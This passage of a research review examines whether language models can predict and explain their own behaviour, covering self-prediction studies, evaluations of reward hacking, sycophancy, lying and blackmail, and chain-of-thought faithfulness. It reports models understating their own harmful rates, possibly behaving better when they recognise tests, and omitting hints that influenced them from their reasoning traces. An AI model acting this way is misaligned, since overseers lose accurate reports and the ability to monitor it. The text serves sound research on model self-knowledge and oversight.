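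Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its reply would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". Other questions were about whether the reply would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that brings more wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

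The experiment had four steps:

1. Record how a model answers many prompts.
2. Fine-tune that model to predict properties of its own answers, using 30,000 examples.
3. Fine-tune a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model.
4. Test both on kinds of prompt that were absent from training.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
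|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model overall, so general ability can't explain the gap. More data wouldn't have closed it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

In a second test, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new examples contained no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where this training changed its answer, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

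Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, computing its reply internally and then identifying the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since the network can't compose a whole story internally before answering. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

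*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better just because the two models differ. A model processes every prompt with its own weights, so GPT-4o may partly simulate GPT-4o even when the question is about Llama. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that simulation counts as privileged access, but hold that introspection in a stricter sense also requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. For predicting behaviour, this distinction matters less than how narrow the skill is. Before training, GPT-4o's accuracy was only 32.6%, little better than always guessing the most common answer. Anyone who wants to know how a model would answer one short prompt can also run the model on that prompt.

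### Describing a tendency learned from examples

Self-knowledge would be more useful if it covered general tendencies. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues tested whether it does. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about it. A model trained to take risky gambles described its predisposition as "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that another, trained on examples of insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure".

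In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models. In the third, the model learned to avoid a particular word while manipulating a user into saying it. The table shows how often the models' answers matched what they had learned.

| Learned behaviour | Fine-tuning across all layers | One small change in one layer | One fixed vector |
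|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risky gambles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Making the user say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

For the last column, the researchers left the weights alone and added the same vector (a list of numbers) to the network's internal activity each time. That was enough to produce the self-descriptions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes a similar earlier finding, about risky gambles, as a sign of an introspective mechanism. That finding also fits a simpler explanation, because one of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that pushes a model towards risk could make it both take the gamble and answer "risk", without the model detecting anything about itself.

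In *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to make choices using randomly generated weights for each attribute of the options. They could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing a record of their choices. This is stronger evidence, because general associations with risk or bad code couldn't have produced the right answers.

Even if the simpler explanation is right, the descriptions are true and could help developers. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models made harmful by fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, and that these descriptions shifted back after corrective training. But all these tendencies came from narrow training on one behaviour, whereas those of a released model come from its whole training and vary with the situation.

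### Predicting rates across nine evaluations

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict that variation. Their nine evaluations covered discrimination, misuse of tools, sycophancy, cheating for points, lying under pressure, two aspects of an airline agent's conduct, extreme acts such as blackmail, and ordinary accuracy. Each evaluation has multiple conditions. For example, the conditions in the sycophancy evaluation are academic subjects, and the rate for each is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another.

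The study compared 15 ways of predicting these rates for 12 model entries. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once with reasoning off and once with low-effort reasoning. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, so it measures how well a method predicts where a behaviour is more common. A method that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this on sycophancy, predicting that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject.

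| Information available | Who predicts, and about whom | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
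| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody (a plain average) | 0.53 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in behaviour across conditions that the predictions account for. That share is about 6% for a correlation of 0.24 and about 0.2% for 0.04. These figures are rough because each correlation is an average over many pairs of model and evaluation.

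Results improved somewhat, to a correlation of 0.22, when models only had to choose which of two described situations would make them more likely to act. Sampling the model's behaviour in newly written scenarios did worse, at 0.14, except in the evaluation of blackmail and similar acts, where the correlation was 0.56, higher than with any other method.

### Taking the self out of the question

The most important comparison is the generic-subject control, in which the model gets the same information but predicts what "capable AI agents in general" would do. If models had privileged access and used it, their predictions should be worse when the question is about AI agents in general instead of "you". With the exact test items, the correlation was 0.28 for the generic question and 0.24 for the question about the model itself, a difference that could easily be chance.

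The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated even more strongly with a model's behaviour, at 0.35, but averaging gives them an advantage because it removes some of the individual errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's predictions at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the other models.

Giving models records of their own past behaviour didn't reveal privileged access either. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's record than the model itself did, though Sonnet may just be a better forecaster. To control for forecasting ability, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read every record, including its own. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

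In a further test on ordinary accuracy, the smaller models saw the exact questions and predicted how a named model would do on them. Their predictions about other models matched their own results (0.28) better than the results of the models they were asked about (0.21). This supports the suspicion that a model simulates itself whichever model it is asked about. It also means that the generic-subject control is incomplete, since a model asked about AI in general may still rely on its own reaction to the item.

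Slama and colleagues found that models' stated preferences predicted their donation advice, but the study did not control for preferences that most models share, which could explain much of the match.

### How much there was to know

A low correlation could also mean that there was little to predict, or that the measurements were too noisy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is around 80% and a test uses 20 questions per subject. Chance alone then gives each measured score a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.008. If the true accuracies differ between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 0.01. The reliability of the scores is the true variance divided by the total, and its square root is the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor could expect:

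noise ceiling = √(0.01 / (0.01 + 0.008)) ≈ 0.75

Blandfort and Pawar used simulation to estimate such a ceiling for every pair of model and evaluation, and left out pairs with a reliability below 0.5. Self-prediction from the exact items typically reached only 27% of its ceiling, so noise explains little of the failure.

The cross-model mean shows how much of a model's behaviour it shares with others. It is the average measured rate of the other models in each condition, and it uses no information about the model in question. If it correlates with the model's behaviour at r, and the noise ceiling is c, the share of reliable variation specific to the model is about

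1 − (r / c)<sup>2</sup>

For example, if r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75<sup>2</sup>, or 44%. The next table gives the correlations for each evaluation, with both kinds of prediction based on the exact items.

| Evaluation | What the rate measures | About itself | About AI in general | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Correct answers | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
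| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| DiscrimEval | Difference in decisions between demographic groups | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Airline agent, policy | Making a forbidden change to a booking | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Airline agent, transfer | Handing the case to a person | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
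| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in capability was specific to the model. A failure to show self-knowledge about capability is therefore weak evidence that models lack it. For the airline agent's policy violations, the model-specific share was about 97%, so a model had much more to know about itself. However, the models saw only the start of those long conversations, and their weak predictions may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting the rest.

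There is slight evidence that self-prediction draws on more than shared knowledge. After accounting for the cross-model mean, self-prediction from the exact items still correlated with behaviour at 0.12, mainly because of sycophancy and DiscrimEval. But a model could achieve this by reading the items well, without knowing anything about itself.

In a new situation, the cross-model mean isn't a practical substitute for asking a model to predict its own behaviour, because someone has to measure the other models there first. Where measurements of similar models exist, they are a far better guide than the model's own prediction.

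### The flattering shift

Putting "you" in the question consistently made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates that were on average 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On capability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

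| Evaluation | Error in predictions about itself | Error in predictions about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 points | +5 points |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Airline agent, policy | −12 | −5 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 |

A negative error means that the model predicted less harmful behaviour than it showed. The generic question reduced the understatement on four of these evaluations. On reward hacking, however, it produced a large overestimate, while the self-report was nearly right. Across all nine evaluations, self-reports were off by an average of 25 points and answers to the generic question by 27. Asking about AI in general removes much of the flattering bias but does not make individual estimates more accurate.

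The wording of the question may also change the kind of answer a model gives. The six smaller models answered the same items about themselves and about AI assistants. In 27% of pairs, they gave exactly 0% for themselves and a higher figure for AI assistants, while the reverse happened in only 3%. Their answers about themselves often stated a policy, such as "I would not", while their answers about AI assistants estimated a frequency. So a model asked to predict its behaviour may instead be stating the norm it endorses. On PropensityBench, the 0% answers persisted even after the researchers described in detail how the test would put pressure on the model.

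### The fixed-point problem

Perhaps models predict their own behaviour poorly only because nobody trained them to do it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own answers to questions about many kinds of behaviour. But fine-tuning can also change the behaviour itself, because it changes the weights that produce it. For example, a model that gives in to pressure 30% of the time might learn to report 30%, but if the training also lowers the actual rate to 20%, the report is now wrong.

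One could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that may change the behaviour once more. If b(M) is the behaviour of model M, each round produces

M<sub>next</sub> = finetune(M<sub>0</sub>, b(M))

where M<sub>0</sub> is the original model. The process reaches a fixed point only when training on a model's record produces a model with that same record.

The models predicted how much their own answers depended on wording. For example, a model might affirm a behaviour 60% of the time when "yes" expresses it and 40% of the time when "no" does, a gap of 20 points. The table shows how well the models predicted these gaps in 40 categories kept out of training.

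| Model | Before training | After training, new behaviour | After training, old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The problem is clearest in Qwen, whose predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Testing them against the training record would therefore overstate how well Qwen could predict its current behaviour. Gemma's behaviour barely changed, and its predictions fitted the old and new behaviour almost equally well. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama's predictions also partly describe its old behaviour, but the figures don't clearly support this, because the predictions fitted its new behaviour better.

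Training on rates improved self-reports on DiscrimEval in all four models, but did not consistently improve them on capability or sycophancy. Even on DiscrimEval, some of the improvement came from three of the models behaving more like other models, which made them easier for anyone to predict. For example, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41, while the correlation between the cross-model mean and Gemma's behaviour rose by 0.12.

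Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to reduce the problem. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if someone removed a cue from the prompt, such as a hint from the user, while penalising changes in its ordinary behaviour. Some behaviour changed anyway, though the training examples still described the old behaviour. When the old and new behaviour called for different predictions, the model favoured the prediction that fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, its predictions fitted the old behaviour better.

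The effect persisted even when all the training examples described Llama 3.1 8B. The correct predictions for Llama matched those for Qwen in only 53% of cases, yet Qwen's predictions still fitted its own behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. A model trained on a fixed record therefore doesn't necessarily describe how it used to behave. But each model learned about only one kind of cue, and it predicted its behaviour on individual prompts rather than rates across many situations.

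### One answer or a rate across situations

This difference between individual answers and rates may explain why the studies seem to disagree. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' style of training on four models, then tested the same models on their own evaluations.

| Model | Correct predictions about single answers | Self-report correlation | Correlation with exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
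| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

All four models became better at predicting single answers, but their predictions of how they behave across situations hardly changed.

Blandfort and Pawar conjecture that a model can learn to predict its reply to a particular prompt because a single run of the network on that prompt, called a forward pass, already contains information about the likely reply. Training only has to teach the model to report that information. No single forward pass represents a rate across many situations, because the rate results from applying the same weights to all of them. On their account, training can then only teach the model to associate a type of question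 with a number, which wouldn't carry over to other types.

On this account, a model could learn to report the probability that it answers 42 to one fixed request, because that probability exists in a single forward pass, unlike the rate at which it gives in to users across a hundred chemistry questions. Betley and colleagues' results are also compatible with the conjecture. If one fixed vector can produce both risky choices and the description "risk-seeking", the tendency is present in every forward pass, including the one in which the model describes itself.

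The last column of the table is harder to explain. When the model is given the exact items, it predicts its behaviour on one at a time and software averages the results, so no forward pass has to represent a rate. Training on single answers didn't consistently help here, although it should have. The skill may be too narrow, since predicting the second word of a reply is very different from predicting whether a user's objection will change the answer. Blandfort and Pawar present their account as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by checking whether an open model's internal activity contains its own rates.

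Current models also mispredict their own responses to single prompts. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a maths problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both had predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code for another prompt would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples used them.

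Training improved models' predictions of their own behaviour in three families of open models, but Zeng and colleagues found no consistent sign that the improvement came from privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models' predictions improved on both familiar and new kinds of prompt. Better predictions are useful whether they come from introspection or from a better understanding of how language models respond to prompts.

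### How far the negative result reaches

Blandfort and Pawar fixed their main claims before scoring the final test data. Of the 13 results they expected, nine held, one held partly and three did not. One of those three concerned model size. The larger models' self-reports were better by only 0.02, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so the study can't rule out a modest improvement with scale. The study also tested reasoning only at low effort, and longer reasoning might let a model consider more situations before giving a rate.

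All nine evaluations use public material, which models may have seen in training. That should make prediction easier, so it doesn't explain the poor results, but it may affect the behaviour itself. Some of the larger models never misbehaved in any condition of an evaluation, and the researchers had to exclude those cases because there was no variation to predict. These models may really be that safe, or they may have recognised the tests and behaved better than they would elsewhere. A model that recognised a test could correctly describe how it usually behaves and still appear wrong.

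## Whether models can explain how they reached an answer

An explanation is harder to check than a prediction because it names a cause, and we can't tell what caused an answer from the answer alone. Psychologists studying people avoided this problem by controlling the cause themselves.

### Reasons people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

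Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain such a choice by judging which causes are plausible, not by observing the process behind it. Their explanation is therefore right only when the real cause is also plausible. In another of their experiments that supports this, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted almost exactly the same effect. This resembles the generic-subject control for language models, because people who had not gone through the process gave the same account of it as people who had.

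The researchers picked situations in which they expected people to explain their choices wrongly, so these experiments don't show how often people do so in daily life.

In the main reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report what they paid attention to if they are asked promptly and for a specific memory. Many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review came too late or were about something that was never in memory. For example, a shopper can't remember how she would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order. When people state their reasons while working, their reports fit what they do well. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

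This suggests that people may know the steps of a decision without knowing what started them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a decision process and its psychological causes. The shoppers' answers were still unjustified, because the interviewers asked as soon as each person had chosen, and the shoppers denied the influence when they could have said that they didn't know. In 1978, Smith and Miller recommended that psychologists study the conditions under which people have access to their mental processes, instead of asking whether they have it at all. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people were often highly accurate about how they had chosen between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent.

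### Reasoning traces and hints

Readers naturally treat a model's written reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, as an explanation. Researchers call a trace faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, and the usual test has the same logic as the stockings experiment:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
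3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave an early demonstration that models can leave out what influenced their answers. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they changed models' answers by adding text that hinted at a particular one, and the models' reasoning didn't mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length also usually left the hint out. In some cases, a reasoning model has written "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

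Newer models mention hints more often. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced them. In the rest, someone reading the trace would not have learned of the influence. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend on how acknowledgement is scored. With a different scoring method, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from 81.0% to 71.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B rose from 84.9% to 94.7%.

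In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a trace can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest. They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces for answers influenced by the hint didn't mention it. They then replaced those traces with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have been helping to produce it. The answer changed in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B with one type of hint.

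They also sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. If c of n traces mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. For the professor's opinion, the chance for Gemma 3 4B was close to 0.9 with 16 traces. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model often omits the hint for brevity. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach 0.9 with 16 attempts, and most users read one trace. The other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

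Their last argument is that a hint can affect an answer through a trace that never mentions the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for A, and those arguments might then lead it to answer A. The arguments would be a real cause of the answer, much as an inserted sentence changed the model's next move in Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment. But they wouldn't explain why the model argued for A. Whether the trace is called unfaithful or incomplete makes little difference to someone trying to detect an improper influence.

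### How a model adds two numbers

When a model answers without writing out any steps, it has no written record to draw on if it explains the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some pathways in the network estimate the sum, while others compute its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results combine to give 95.

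When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. That method is correct, but the network had not used it. The researchers traced the pathways in a simplified copy of the network, so some details may be wrong, but the process they found differs greatly from carrying.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits this case well, because carrying is the most plausible account of how someone adds two numbers. It is also the account a model is most likely to have learned, since its training text contains many explanations of carrying but no description of the model's own pathways, which did not exist when people wrote the text. The question may also be ambiguous, because people who ask "how did you get that?" often want a method they can follow.

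### What would count as introspection

An explanation could match the process by luck or general knowledge, so researchers who use the word "introspection" ask for more than accuracy. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state:

1. **Accuracy:** The description is true.
2. **Grounding:** The description would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to do so is accurate, but its answer isn't grounded.
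3. **Internality:** The model doesn't infer the state from text it has already written.
4. **Metacognitive representation:** The model registers the fact about its state before reporting it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because of the push.

Singh and colleagues require privileged access, meaning dependence on internal states beyond what the input alone would reveal. Their stricter requirement is second-order computation, in which a model represents its own states as such. This requirement is close to Lindsey's fourth condition. An alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity passed some threshold would be accurate and grounded, but it would not represent its own states as such. Singh and colleagues argue that accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish such an alarm from a system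 that monitors itself.

When a model seems to have privileged access to its own workings, there is often another explanation. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared models' answers to questions about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. Any advantage a model had in describing itself came largely from similarity between models. In a second paper, Song and colleagues propose that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could produce using the same amount of computation or less.

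Singh and colleagues applied a test of this kind to an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting information. In that experiment, a model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris is given a text claiming it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the network's activity favoured the learned answer, divided the cases into three groups, and asked the model which group each case belonged to. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on only the network's initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers were right 50% and 57% of the time. The models' accuracy therefore doesn't show that they had consulted their own internal activity.

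### Injected concepts

Lindsey's main experiment avoids this problem because it changes the model's internal state without changing the prompt. To find a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the network's activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. The test prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activity in one layer while the model replied.

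A reply counted as a detection only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last requirement matters because an injected concept soon affects what a model writes. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought, which it could have inferred from reading its own reply.

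At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 different words. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the detections.

The ability depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. Replies that passed the test also contained claims nobody could check, such as that the thought felt unnaturally intense.

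In an experiment closer to an ordinary request for an explanation, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. Its account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, and a researcher could make the account false by changing that state.

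Singh and colleagues question whether models detect the injection itself or only that something is odd. Every injection trial in Lindsey's experiment was also unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing the oddity alone. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts.

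This is a good reason not to describe those models as monitoring their own activity. It is weaker evidence about Opus 4.1, which outside researchers could not test in this way. A model also couldn't identify the injected concept just from a sense that something is odd, although the injection itself pushes the model towards the right word. Either way, the report depends on the internal change. The dispute is over how specific that dependence is and whether it counts as introspection.

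### Reported weights

Plunkett and colleagues, who found that models could report the random weights behind their choices, also measured how accurate the reports were. They had trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 invented decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat. Each decision-maker had a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, and chose the option with the higher total:

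score = Σ<sub>i</sub> weight<sub>i</sub> × attribute<sub>i</sub>

Suppose, to simplify, that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −30. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A has a ceiling height of 0.9 and a floor area of 0.8, and flat B has 0.4 and 0.1. A scores 72 − 24 = 48 and B scores 32 − 3 = 29, so Macbeth chooses A.

The training examples contained only choices, never weights. The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to work out how heavily each model was weighting each attribute, and asked the model in separate conversations to report those weights. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with those in use.

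| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model, asked about the trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Also trained to report other decision-makers' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New decision-makers, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New decision-makers, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second row shows that general knowledge could not have produced the reports in the first row. The figures for new decision-makers are weaker evidence because nobody had given those characters random weights, so common sense about what people like in a flat could shape both the choices and the reports. For comparison, the best correlation psychologists have found in people is about 0.80.

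Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe their preferences accurately without drawing on whatever produced the choices.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that difference within the network. They trained Qwen3-32B on the same kind of choices and saved copies during training. After 1,000 steps, its choices followed the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. They never trained the model to report anything, and it learned to describe its choices only after it had learned to make them. Four smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well under the same training, but their reports never became accurate.

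The researchers then trained each of the two copies further on a single new character, and repeated this to get 32 matched pairs, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. A similarity of 1 would mean the patterns were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

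Layer 38 of 64 contributed most to reporting in both accurate and inaccurate reporters. It also contributed most to choosing in accurate reporters, but in inaccurate ones layer 49 contributed most to choosing. Inaccurate reporters may therefore store the preference too late in the network for the reporting mechanism to use it. In another experiment that supports this idea, a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences much more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

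To check that the overlap was causal, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer sets of weights than those that reported inaccurately to recover the same share of the effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's explanation and its choice can come from the same source, but it involves simple preferences that researchers trained into the models. The similarity scores of the two groups also overlap, so a low score doesn't prove that a particular model's report is ungrounded. Since the models reported their weights without making a choice, the reports describe a standing preference rather than how the model made a particular decision.

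### Training models to report internal states

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) studied internal events as a model processes particular words. Some models divide their layers into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A typical question was which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". A layer can have as many as 256 experts, so a blind guess would almost always be wrong, but software can look up the right answer.

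Training changes which experts a model uses, so a fixed set of correct answers would go out of date, as in the fixed-point problem with self-prediction. Geiping avoided this by taking the correct answer for each training step from the same run of the network used in that step. The models learned to answer many questions about their use of experts, but not what share of the total weight the top expert had received. When training had changed the correct answer, they mostly gave the new one.

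An accurate answer could still come from having learned which experts usually handle which words. Geiping reduced the reward for answers that a simple lookup table would get right, then tested cases in which two experts were almost tied. In these cases, tiny rounding differences can change which expert is chosen even when the text stays the same. The model usually named one of the two experts, but it could only guess which one the network had used. When Geiping forced the network to use different experts, the reports stayed more accurate than chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one. The reports therefore seem to depend partly on which experts the network actually used and partly on which ones it usually uses.

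### Which explanations depend on the process

The best evidence that a model's explanation depends on the process it describes comes from cases where researchers could change that process, or compare its internal parts with those that produced the report. These cases include reports of trained preferences, a minority of reports about injected concepts and, to some extent, trained reports about experts. In all of them, the model answered narrow questions about a state that researchers had identified in advance.

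With reasoning traces, by contrast, the answer often depends on the trace. A reader may therefore learn a good deal from the trace about how the model got from its arguments to its answer, but much less about why it produced those arguments.

The evidence that models can explain how they reached an answer is weakest in the ordinary case, when a user asks a model why it said something. The explanation may be right, especially when the real cause is also the obvious one. But Claude's description of carrying the 1 was fluent and plausible, and nothing in its wording showed that the network had added the numbers another way.

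## How much a self-report should count as evidence

The less often models would give a particular self-report if it were false, the more that report should count as evidence.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose that D is a disposition, such as never using a forbidden tool, and S is a model's statement that it has D. By Bayes' rule,

odds of D after hearing S = odds of D before × P(S | D) / P(S | not D)

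The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The statement is evidence for the disposition only to the extent that a model with the disposition is more likely to make it than a model without the disposition.

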